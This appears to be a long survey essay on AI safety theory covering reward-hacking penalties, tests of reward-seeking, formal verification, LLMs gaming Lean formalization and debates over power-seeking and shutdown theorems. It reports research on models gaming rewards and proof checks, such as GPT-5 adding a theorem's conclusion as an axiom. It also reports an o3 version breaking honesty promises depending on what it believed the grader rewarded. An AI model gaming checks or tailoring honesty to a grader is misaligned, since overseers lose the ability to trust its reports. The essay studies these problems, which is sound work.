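Without the penalty, the robot throws boxes all day. With it, the robot packs carefully about 96% of the time and does much better than the reference policy, but it also throws boxes more than four times as often as that policy does. The theorem is about average return, so it allows a rare harm to become more frequent if gains elsewhere make up for it.

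Suppose the reference policy never throws boxes. The proxy and the true reward agree about everything it does, so r is 1 and λ falls to 0. The theorem still holds, because it covers only policies that avoid every state and action the reference policy avoids. But it doesn't cover a robot that discovers throwing, and people often worry most about tricks that nobody has seen before.

### Traffic, insulin and tomatoes

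Developers already use a related penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences. The usual penalty uses KL divergence to measure how much the model's output probabilities differ from what they were before this training.

Laidlaw and colleagues change this in two ways. They compare the states a policy reaches as well as its actions, because small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time takes a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also replace KL divergence with χ², which more heavily penalizes behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If a policy does something 100 times as often as the reference policy, each occurrence counts as about 4.6 in the average that defines KL divergence and 99 in the one that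 defines χ².

They tested the penalties in five settings. Besides traffic and insulin, these were pandemic restrictions, a chatbot and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid, the robot can raise its proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant appear watered. The table gives median true returns over five training runs (higher is better):

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
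|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in all five cases, so they all fit the new definition. The recommended penalty beat both the reference policy and the usual penalty in every setting. But this safety can limit performance, as in the pandemic setting, where the policy improved only slightly on the reference when much better ones existed. A designer who wants a system to do things no one has done before may not have a reference policy close to the desired behaviour.

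These figures also come from the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. The ideal strength depends on how well the proxy correlates with the true reward, which a designer usually can't measure. However, χ² penalties on states and actions worked over a fairly wide range of strengths. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. They didn't train a chatbot on it directly, because with enough optimization it could be hacked too.

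### The right output for the wrong reason

Both definitions compare returns, so they cover what a policy does but not what the system is aiming at. A model can exploit a flawed reward without having any concept of reward, which fits Turner's point that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. A model can also aim at its grader's approval when the reward has no flaws. In training, it would then behave exactly like a model that wanted what its developers wanted. The two would behave differently only if the grader made mistakes or was no longer there.

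Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this second disposition reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker should therefore change its behaviour when those beliefs change, which they tested as follows:

1. Make two copies of a model.
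2. Train the first on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. Train the second on documents that swap these preferences.
3. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks that don't mention the preferences.
4. Compare how often each copy uses each style. If both lean towards the style they believe the grader likes, the model is siding with the grader.

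Telling a model about only the grader's taste wouldn't work, because a helpful model might infer that users share it. Putting the preferences in the prompt could also fail, because the model might realize it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they knew had been trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please every time.

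They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

Another test forced a choice between completing a task and keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor:

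| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. So it became no less honest when it believed the grader rewarded completion, but much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is good evidence that its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward, at least in this task. It is weaker evidence about the o3 OpenAI released, which had safety training.

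Reward hacking and reward-seeking also seem to be connected. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same trend. This was one person's course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that all training of this kind produces reward-seekers.

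### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

Training can favour a reward-seeker over a well-intentioned model, or the reverse, even if the grader can't distinguish them, because a trait can spread when it tends to accompany high scores. Suppose half of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.4. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share that involve such reasoning rises from 50% to 60%, although the reward function never refers to it.

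*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In a small simulated policy, the reward depended only on each action's hidden quality. A trait became more common if it was positively correlated with quality and rarer if it was negatively correlated. If no action displayed the trait, training couldn't change its frequency.

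Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from several organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The team reports that the framework held up across different models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

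A separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, similarly suggests that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. The intuition is that a trick for one coding environment earns nothing in the next, while working out what the grader rewards can raise the score in all of them. Developers usually hope that varied training will teach a model the intended goal, as moving the coin around during training might have done for the CoinRun agent. This works when the wrong goal sometimes earns a lower score than the right one, but a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards gets full marks every time.

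## Proofs of safety that hold relative to a specification

If nobody can tell what a trained system is aiming at, developers could instead demand a proof that its actions will be safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general plan for this. Its co-authors include Russell and Omohundro, and Skalse had earlier led the work on the strict definition of reward hacking.

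They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They hope AI will become safer, as bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

### What the certificate asserts

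A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three components besides the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

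In their formal definition, the AI is a policy π. The world model m gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification φ takes a policy and a model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, for example

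φ(π, m) ≥ 0.999999

The real world doesn't appear in this formula. A certificate proves that one policy, in one model, scores well enough on one specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give an informal definition, which further requires that the specification express the risks society is willing to accept and that the model cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The formal definition omits both requirements. The paper deserves credit for stating these bridge premises, but the verifier can't check either one.

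### A pump that never exceeds the limit

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient painkillers, and the doctors want to keep the amount in the patient's body at or below 10 mg. In the model, the body clears 20% of the drug every hour, and the pump then adds a dose. If x is the amount present after one dose and u is the next dose, the new amount is

0.8x + u

An AI system proposes the doses. A simple controller cuts any dose that would take the total above 10 mg, so u is never more than 10 − 0.8x. The proof of safety is short:

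1. The patient starts with none of the drug, which is below the limit.
2. If there is at most 10 mg after one dose, at most 8 mg is left an hour later. There is always room for another 2 mg, so the controller never faces an impossible choice.
3. The controller never allows a dose larger than the room available, so the new total is also at most 10 mg.
4. The same reasoning applies every hour, so the total never exceeds 10 mg, whatever doses the AI proposes.

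This covers even an AI that is trying to cause an overdose. Now suppose that three patients in severe pain each get as much as the controller allows, which is 10 mg at first and 2 mg every hour after that. The controller doesn't measure the drug in the blood, so it relies on the model's figure. A day later, the situation is:

| Patient | Amount in the model | Amount in the body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
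| Clears 20% an hour, as the model assumes | 10 mg | 10 mg | Safe |
| Has weak kidneys and clears 5% an hour | 10 mg | 31 mg | Overdose |
| Clears 20% an hour but has taken sleeping pills | 10 mg | 10 mg | May stop breathing |

The proof is correct in all three cases. The patient with weak kidneys comes to harm because the model contains a false assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues' remedy is to let the model allow a range of possibilities, all of which the verifier must then check. If the clearance rate could be anything from 5% to 20%, the controller has to plan for the slowest rate and can give only 0.5 mg an hour after the first dose. That protects the patient with weak kidneys but leaves the ordinary patient with about 2.5 mg, a quarter of the limit, which may do little for the pain.

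The patient who took sleeping pills is a harder case. The amount of painkiller stayed within the limit in reality as well as in the model, so a more accurate clearance rate would not have helped. Somebody has to think of drug interactions and then rewrite both the model and the specification, perhaps in terms of breathing. Checking the proof would not reveal this need, because every step in it is valid.

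Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system as it runs for signs that the model is wrong, and having a backup ready to take over. An oxygen sensor on the patient's finger would help here, but only because we already know to watch the patient's breathing.

They also suggest a way to discount a guarantee for doubts about the model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the specification should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For hourly doses over 30 days, n is 720. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability is 49%, and if ε is one in ten thousand, it is 93%. So a useful guarantee over a month needs a very small ε, and the evidence that ε is that small has to come from patients.

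### Mars landers and DNA

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody will get strong guarantees of this kind for the AI threats people care about most, at least in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

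He thinks most of the danger from AI is in the equivalent of that 80%. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he says, we would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. We would also need to know the body's starting state, and a Google project that took years had mapped about a millionth of one brain. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, likewise says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

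A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he was attacking the wrong proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and a machine could presumably manage that by checking each order against a list, without simulating anybody. This is a fair reply, but the same paper describes a more ambitious system that would reject any sequence that could be used to make substances harmful to human health. Its world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and Dickson's objection applies to it. The worry about AI and biology is largely about new pathogens, which aren't on any list, so the system that is easy to verify would leave most of that worry unaddressed.

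Dickson also points out that a proof applies to a description of a machine. A buyer can't easily tell whether the actual machine matches that description, with no faulty parts or hidden back door, and somebody using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one answer, which is to build systems from simple verified parts, down to the hardware, with a protocol that reveals tampering. That might work for a new data centre, but it would be much harder for the machines people already own.

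### What the proponents say back

Some of the claims Dickson attacks are very strong. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) write that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Dalrymple and colleagues are more careful, and say that models of social phenomena can't be as rigorous as models of sensors. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which Dalrymple wrote as a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), says only that scientific world models combined with proofs "may be the answer".

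To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that:

- a model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount;
- an AI that could carry out a complicated plan against humanity would itself need to predict the world accurately, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models are possible too;
- every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

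The last reply seems right to me and is probably the best reason to like the proposal. If a hospital can read the pump's model, a pharmacist can ask why it doesn't mention other drugs. The reply about complicated plans is weaker, because someone who wants to harm the patient on the pump needs to know only one dangerous drug combination, while the verifier's model has to include them all.

In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but said that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind instead of having to verify existing ones. This is also the usual answer to the undecidability theorems. He said his aim is to protect infrastructure from attack by AI. He wants software with no security holes, hardware that leaks no signals, and cryptographic keys that no adversary of a specified kind can steal.

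Another commenter agreed that programmers could one day prove their own software nearly immune to attack, but thought that proving it harmless to everything else was a different problem. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every server the program might reach and every way each one could break. This is the same problem as with the sleeping pill, and the commenter expected it to be far worse in biology.

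The discussion also covered an AI that builds its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, beyond the reach of any verified hardware. Omohundro accepted that this problem is "potentially huge". His version of the programme therefore aims to prove roughly that attackers of a specified kind can't break into a specified system, which is a narrower claim than "AI systems will not harm people". Such a proof is worth having and seems achievable, but someone has to argue separately how much of the danger it removes.

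In a FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes how his group trained a neural network to add numbers, automatically extracted a Python program from it, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the training data. The proof avoids the dispute about modelling because everybody agrees on what addition is. Tegmark also argues that general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. But drug companies get their bounds from trials on patients, so the comparison supports measuring risk more than proving safety.

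### From English to Lean

Omohundro also repeated a forecast that AI systems would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, which he thought would make many more proofs possible. The forecast now looks cautious, since Levine cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026. Dickson had also expected AI to help with proofs, but he doubted that it would help nearly as much with models and specifications.

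People often check AI-written proofs with Lean. The definitions, statement and proof are all code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can be only a few hundred lines long, so people who understand the checker can trust a proof without understanding the proof itself.

Anyone relying on a proof also has to understand the statement it proves. Suppose the designers of a drug pump want to prove that the patient has at most 10 mg in their body at every hour, but somebody writes "at some hour" instead. Lean will accept a proof that uses hour zero, before the pump has given any drug. That proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the patient stays within the limit afterward. Lean's kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so it can't check faithfulness, which is the match between that statement and what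 its author meant.

The guaranteed-safe proposal suggests training one AI to translate informal mathematics into formal statements and another to prove them. If the second AI proves a statement, and the statement is as useful for proving other things as the informal original was, it counts as a correct translation and becomes training data. But provability is a poor sign of faithfulness, because a mistranslation can be easier to prove than the original, as when "at every hour" becomes "at some hour". The usefulness test would catch many such mistakes in ordinary mathematics, where later theorems build on earlier ones, but fewer in safety specifications, because a specification is usually the final statement to be proved.

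### Do language models cheat at translation?

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models exploit this gap, using 303 logic problems in English and two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem has premises and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion follows. The model translates the premises into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then tries to prove or disprove the theorem in Lean. An unfaithful translation counts as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful one would not.

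There were four set-ups. In three of them, the model did everything in one pass. It could choose its own answer, or the researchers told it which answer to prove, or they told it which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. In the fourth, the model wrote the translation first and then received a locked copy to prove. The table shows how often a model reached a wrong definite answer with a proof that Lean accepted, as a share of all attempts:

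| Set-up | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, free choice of answer | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| One pass, told which answer to prove | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| One pass, told which answer to prove, with the hint | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Translation first, then proof | 14.0% | 12.2% |

In the one-pass set-ups, the models usually admitted failure when they couldn't prove the assigned statement. Kim and colleagues had another language model examine 124 of the wrong answers from these set-ups, and it judged the translation faithful in 95. A valid proof from a faithful translation shouldn't give a wrong answer, so many of these problems were probably ambiguous or had the wrong official answer. Unfaithful translations accounted for 35% of the wrong answers when the models had the hint and 16% when they didn't. But the samples are small, and Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in one pass.

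Locking the translation as a safeguard led to more trouble. GPT-5 added axioms to the locked version in 107 of 909 attempts, typically after its first proofs had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Such changes are easy to catch by comparing the two versions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked version, but its errors were in the original translation, so they can't be found this way.

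In one problem, a premise says that somebody won at a certain place, and the conclusion says that they won a certain event held there. The conclusion follows only with the extra premise that whoever wins at the place wins the event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the event. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then honestly reported that the answer was uncertain.

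The real rate of unfaithful translation may be higher than these figures, because the judging model also made mistakes. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judging model failed to flag the error. The puzzles are also short, with a few premises that anyone can compare with the formal version in a minute or two. A formal model of a hospital or a power grid would be much harder to check.

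People have reported similar behaviour in real work. A grant applicant on Manifund, a funding platform, had seen the coding agent Claude Code "occasionally changing definitions" to make a theorem easier to prove. In Thomas (2026), *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Derek Jones similarly warns about models that swap the original question for an easier one. Neither source includes how often this happens, so they are evidence only that the problem also occurs outside experiments designed to provoke it.

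The applicant proposes that people write the definitions and theorem statements and leave only the proofs to AI. A tool called Comparator can then confirm that the finished proof proves the original statement. People can also add small tests of the definitions, such as proving that a patient with 11 mg in their body violates the pump's specification. Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti* is an experiment in the opposite direction, a library of formal mathematics that AI systems write in full while people direct and review the plans for it.

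The applicant notes that human-written statements work best when they are short compared with their proofs. That holds for much of mathematics and for the pump, but not for a guarantee that an AI will never cause harm, because the statement would have to include the definition of harm and the whole world model.

### Two ways to write down one idea

Careful people can also turn one informal idea into two formal ones that behave differently. An example comes from open-source game theory, which studies programs that can read each other's code before acting. Researchers use it to ask when AI systems might collude, for instance when developers have set one system to monitor another. The usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

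Suppose we want a program that cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. Here are two ways to write it:

- DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate.
- CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

What happens when they play each other was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved it for one particular proof system. The argument is short:

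1. CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped everywhere.
2. The proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping them turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length.
3. The two programs' searches therefore both succeed or both fail, and either way the programs take opposite actions.
4. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates. It would need a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and the system proves only true statements.
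5. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

CupodBot loses out to a defector, which is what we wanted to avoid. Both programs are reasonable translations of the idea, but a proof that one is safe from exploitation doesn't apply to the other.

The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, contains a similar choice. The question is whether smooth solutions can break down. A mathematician can answer no by proving that solutions stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid, or yes by finding a breakdown under some smooth outside force. A proof of breakdown with a force would therefore answer the official question without showing that solutions can break down when there is no force.

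### A gap in a published proof

Checking is very good at finding mistakes in the proofs themselves. A recent case concerns whether DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself. This looks circular, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be "both copies cooperate". If there is a proof of P, both copies find it and cooperate, so P is true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both copies do cooperate.

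That argument applies to programs that can search for proofs indefinitely. Real programs have limited time and memory, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) develops a version for programs that stop searching once proofs reach a certain length. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the work in 2019.

In July 2026, Levine had Anthropic's Claude Fable write about 200 pages of open problems in AI safety overnight. He then asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol to check that the problems were well posed, relevant and open. While checking one of them, Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July, and Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version of it in Lean.

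An AI found the gap seven years after publication by reading a proof written for people, and Lean was used only afterwards. The repair changed the theorem's hypothesis, so anyone who relied on the old version has to check whether the new condition holds in their case. One of Levine's open problems is to establish the condition for a specific proof system and then work out how long the programs must search before two copies cooperate. The Lean version uses a proof calculus designed for the purpose.

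Researchers are machine-checking more safety theorems. Irving (2023) announced a Lean proof of what he called a fairly simple result related to AI safety. According to Levine, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas now collects machine-checked proofs of results in the field, along with verdicts on proposed solutions to his open problems. Mario Brčić, who co-wrote the survey of impossibility theorems, maintains the collection, which should make errors in proofs much rarer. The Manifund applicant, who wants to contribute the same kind of work, admits that the field is shorter of good definitions than of proofs, and that it lacks a mathematical definition of what it means for an AI system to be safe.

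## What a narrower theorem is still good for

If AI safety lacks good definitions more than it lacks proofs, perhaps researchers should stop proving theorems about the definitions they have. The two sides of this dispute don't match the two sides of the dispute over how dangerous AI is. Thorstad doubts the danger but thinks people can learn from the failure of a formal argument, while the AI researcher Richard Ngo takes the danger seriously but thinks theorems about ideal agents can make people understand it less well.

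### Finding the premise that can go

Thornley divides decision theory into three branches. The descriptive branch studies how actual agents behave, and the normative branch studies how rational agents behave. He thinks people have neglected the third branch, which he calls constructive decision theory. It studies how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way. He regards the shutdown problem as more of an engineering problem than a philosophical one.

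Designers can use an impossibility theorem as a checklist of conditions to violate, which is how Thornley came to drop Completeness. This use depends less on bridge premises than forecasting does. If no real agent had complete preferences, we couldn't predict anything about real agents from Thornley's theorems, but designers could still learn from them to avoid Completeness.

A formal model can also show people what they disagree about. Tarsney wanted to state the "important kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence more precisely than Omohundro and Bostrom had, and he says at the start that he isn't defending the whole argument for catastrophe. He and Gallow might have gone on trading examples if they had argued in ordinary prose, but because both wrote down their assumptions, we can trace their disagreement about survival to whether an agent cares how an outcome came about.

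Thorstad gets a similar benefit from a theorem he thinks fails. He uses its failures to work out what a better argument would need, such as assumptions about how an agent learns and the environment it trains in. He also notes that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three possible meanings of "disempowerment", and that POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, matches none of them, which is easy to miss without a written definition.

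*A brief case for theorems*, a forum essay, is more ambitious. It argues that we need safety arguments that still hold when a system becomes more capable or builds a successor, and that perhaps only rigorous arguments can do this. One commenter answered that confidence doesn't require a complete proof. He would be comfortable turning on an AI that was safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture was true, even though nobody has proved the conjecture. The author replied that this was the kind of result the essay was arguing for. It has the form "if X, then this system is safe", and it helps when we are much more confident in X than we were in the system's safety.

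If X guarantees safety, the probability of safety is at least the probability of X. If we start out 60% confident that a system is safe and are 99% sure of X, the theorem raises our confidence to at least 99%. But if X consists of three independent premises and we are 80% sure of each, the theorem guarantees only a 51% probability of safety, which is less than we started with. Theorems about danger work the same way, so Krakovna and Kramar's result supports a worry only as far as we believe that training picks goals more or less at random.

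Another commenter couldn't think of any other kind of security in which theorems help much, and gave examples such as crash tests, burglars and nuclear launch codes. Someone replied that computer security and the consensus mechanisms behind cryptocurrencies both rely on proofs. In those two fields, people write the rules of the system they are protecting, so they can define most of what counts as a break-in. Homeowners have less control, since a burglar can get in by a route they didn't plan for, such as the roof. Theorems about AI should therefore be most useful for the parts of a system that people design, such as access controls, and least useful for the system's effects on the world.

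### The cow that swallowed the hill

In an online exchange with Turner about power-seeking, Ngo argued that researchers shouldn't pay attention to the optimal policy in anything like the real world, because it would be absurdly complex and take infinite computing power to find. He said he knows almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, but can still make useful claims about AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, such as that it won't take over the world.

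Turner compared this objection to hearing an explanation of how spherical cows roll downhill and replying that real cows aren't spheres. He said it is better to start with the sphere and then ask which differences matter enough to model.

Ngo answered that some simple models describe a different phenomenon from the one we care about. In his version of the analogy, Turner's cow has infinite weight, so it seems to roll downhill when the bottom of the hill is actually falling into the cow. He called optimal policies for a table of states "a cheat sheet" and not skill at a task. If a warehouse has 100 shelves, each either full or empty, there are about 10³⁰ possible arrangements, and an optimal policy lists the best action for every one. A real robot has to rely on general rules, and we can't learn from the list where those rules will fail. Ngo compared such a policy to Blockhead, the philosopher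 Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply.

How well an idealization works sometimes depends on a quantity we can vary, such as the step size in training. Theorists often assume that training moves smoothly towards lower error, but real training moves in steps. Suppose the error is x² and x starts at 1. Under smooth training, x always approaches 0. If each step is 0.1 times the slope, x goes to 0.8, then 0.64, and still approaches 0. But if each step is 1.1 times the slope, x goes to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, moving further from 0 each time. The smooth theory is a good guide in this example only if the steps are small enough. A commenter on the defence of theorems imagined a disaster of this kind, in which a team proves its training plan safe but a finite step puts the model on the wrong side of a ridge.

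For theorems about optimal policies, the corresponding question is what happens as the agent gets further from optimal. Turner replied that we can't predict what a very capable agent will do, but we can rule some things out. He doesn't know how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game, but he is confident that Kasparov won't lose to him in two moves. Likewise, people can see that most goals go better if the agent isn't shut down, so a more capable agent should see it too.

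Turner accepted that some arguments from optimality are bad. Suppose a keypad in the warehouse opens a valuable storeroom for anyone who enters the right 20-digit code. An optimal policy enters it on the first attempt, because the definition of optimality doesn't depend on how hard the code is to find. A robot that tried one code every second would need about 3 trillion years to try them all. An agent can stay out of Off without such luck, so it is reasonable to expect the conclusion about shutdown to hold for imperfect agents as well.

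Turner and Tadepalli later proved a similar tendency for agents that are nowhere near optimal, which supports Turner on this point. But Ngo also objected that instrumental convergence concerns the goals an agent has after training, and these might be very different from a sample of reward functions. Perhaps neural networks easily learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. Turner agreed that this was important but still denied that the idealized theory made anyone's reasoning worse. He has since called optimal policies a misleading frame. The later theorem doesn't answer Ngo's objection, because it covers more kinds of agent without making their goals any more realistic.

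### What goes missing in the retelling

Even a good theorem can do harm if people cite it for something it doesn't prove. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release about the containment theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues, says it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". Further down, it gives the narrower result that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would cause harm. Its only objection to cutting the machine off from the internet is that this would make the machine less useful, which is a drawback of control and doesn't show that control is impossible.

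In a subtler example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) credits Krakovna and Kramar with showing that "agents which learn a goal are likely to engage in power-seeking", and calls the formal and theoretical case relatively strong. But the quoted sentence leaves out their openly stated premise about how training picks goals, and "likely" depends on that premise. The review is careful elsewhere and describes the empirical evidence as weak.

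Some of these omissions are hard for readers to notice, and most people who cite the theorems will rely on a summary. In a March 2022 talk to a Harvard student group, Carlsmith described the theorem by Turner and colleagues as showing that, for a large class of objectives, a system has "a strong reason" to reach states with many more options. A commenter who had spent a long time on the paper complained that its limits were poorly explained, and that a reader has to absorb about 20 definitions, each building on others, to know what the theorems prove.

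Thornley documents a longer-running case in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). For about fifteen years, people in AI safety had cited "coherence theorems" as showing that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility, or else it will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own lights. Omohundro, for instance, wrote that if an agent has no vulnerabilities, its "preferences must be representable by a utility function". Thornley looked up the theorems people cited and found that none of them establishes this:

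- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from four conditions on preferences, one of which is Completeness. It doesn't mention self-defeating choices.
- Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs.
- The complete class theorem is about strategies that are worse by the agent's own lights, but it assumes complete preferences at the outset.

An agent that always has to choose something can still have gaps in its preferences, like the one between short and long runs in Thornley's fact-finding agent. So having to choose doesn't make completeness a harmless assumption.

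Some argue that such gaps can lose you money. Suppose you have one between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't close it. You start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against your preferences, but you have lost a dollar. Thornley replies that you can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg and the dollar, you refuse the egg alone and keep the album. He argues that an agent that knows which trades are coming, and plans ahead, can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences. The argument for Completeness therefore needs the further premise that advanced agents won't adopt such a policy.

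Rohin Shah objected to the title. He said that a summary in English can't list every condition of a theorem, and he thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" oddly. He also said that he and others had already made the underlying criticism in different words. But he agreed that people can't argue for AI risk from these theorems alone, and must also explain why an AI would have goals.

Shah is right that writers have to leave some conditions out, but this omission mattered because Completeness was the condition a designer might want to drop. Thornley believes that Soares and colleagues considered only agents with complete preferences because they thought coherence arguments required them. If so, a misreported theorem kept researchers away from a possible solution for years, and they found it by going back to what the theorems assume.

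### The theorem that nobody has named

Proofs also take time that could go to other safety work. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing library with about a million users, complains that many papers "substantially over-claim". He says a proof that relies on a world model only moves the problem elsewhere. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. Starting with such a list makes sense for hazards like the sleeping pills in the drug pump example. He still wants verification to be part of a varied research portfolio.

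A more radical objection is that nobody knows which theorem to prove. In an online discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest researchers, someone asked whether a powerful theorem prover could safely solve part of alignment. One answer was to try stating the theorem that an AI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. On this view, anyone who could state that theorem would already have done more than all the work of aligning the AI.

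Another participant imagined a program that receives a table of the available actions and how good their results would be, and returns an action. If the table gives packing a value of 10, idling 0 and throwing boxes −30, a few lines of code will pick packing, and proving that the program always picks the best action is trivial. The hard part is filling in the table, which requires predicting the consequences of each action and judging how good they are. The participant didn't rule out a simpler theorem that would help, but had never heard a convincing account of why proving one particular conjecture was all humanity needed to be safe.

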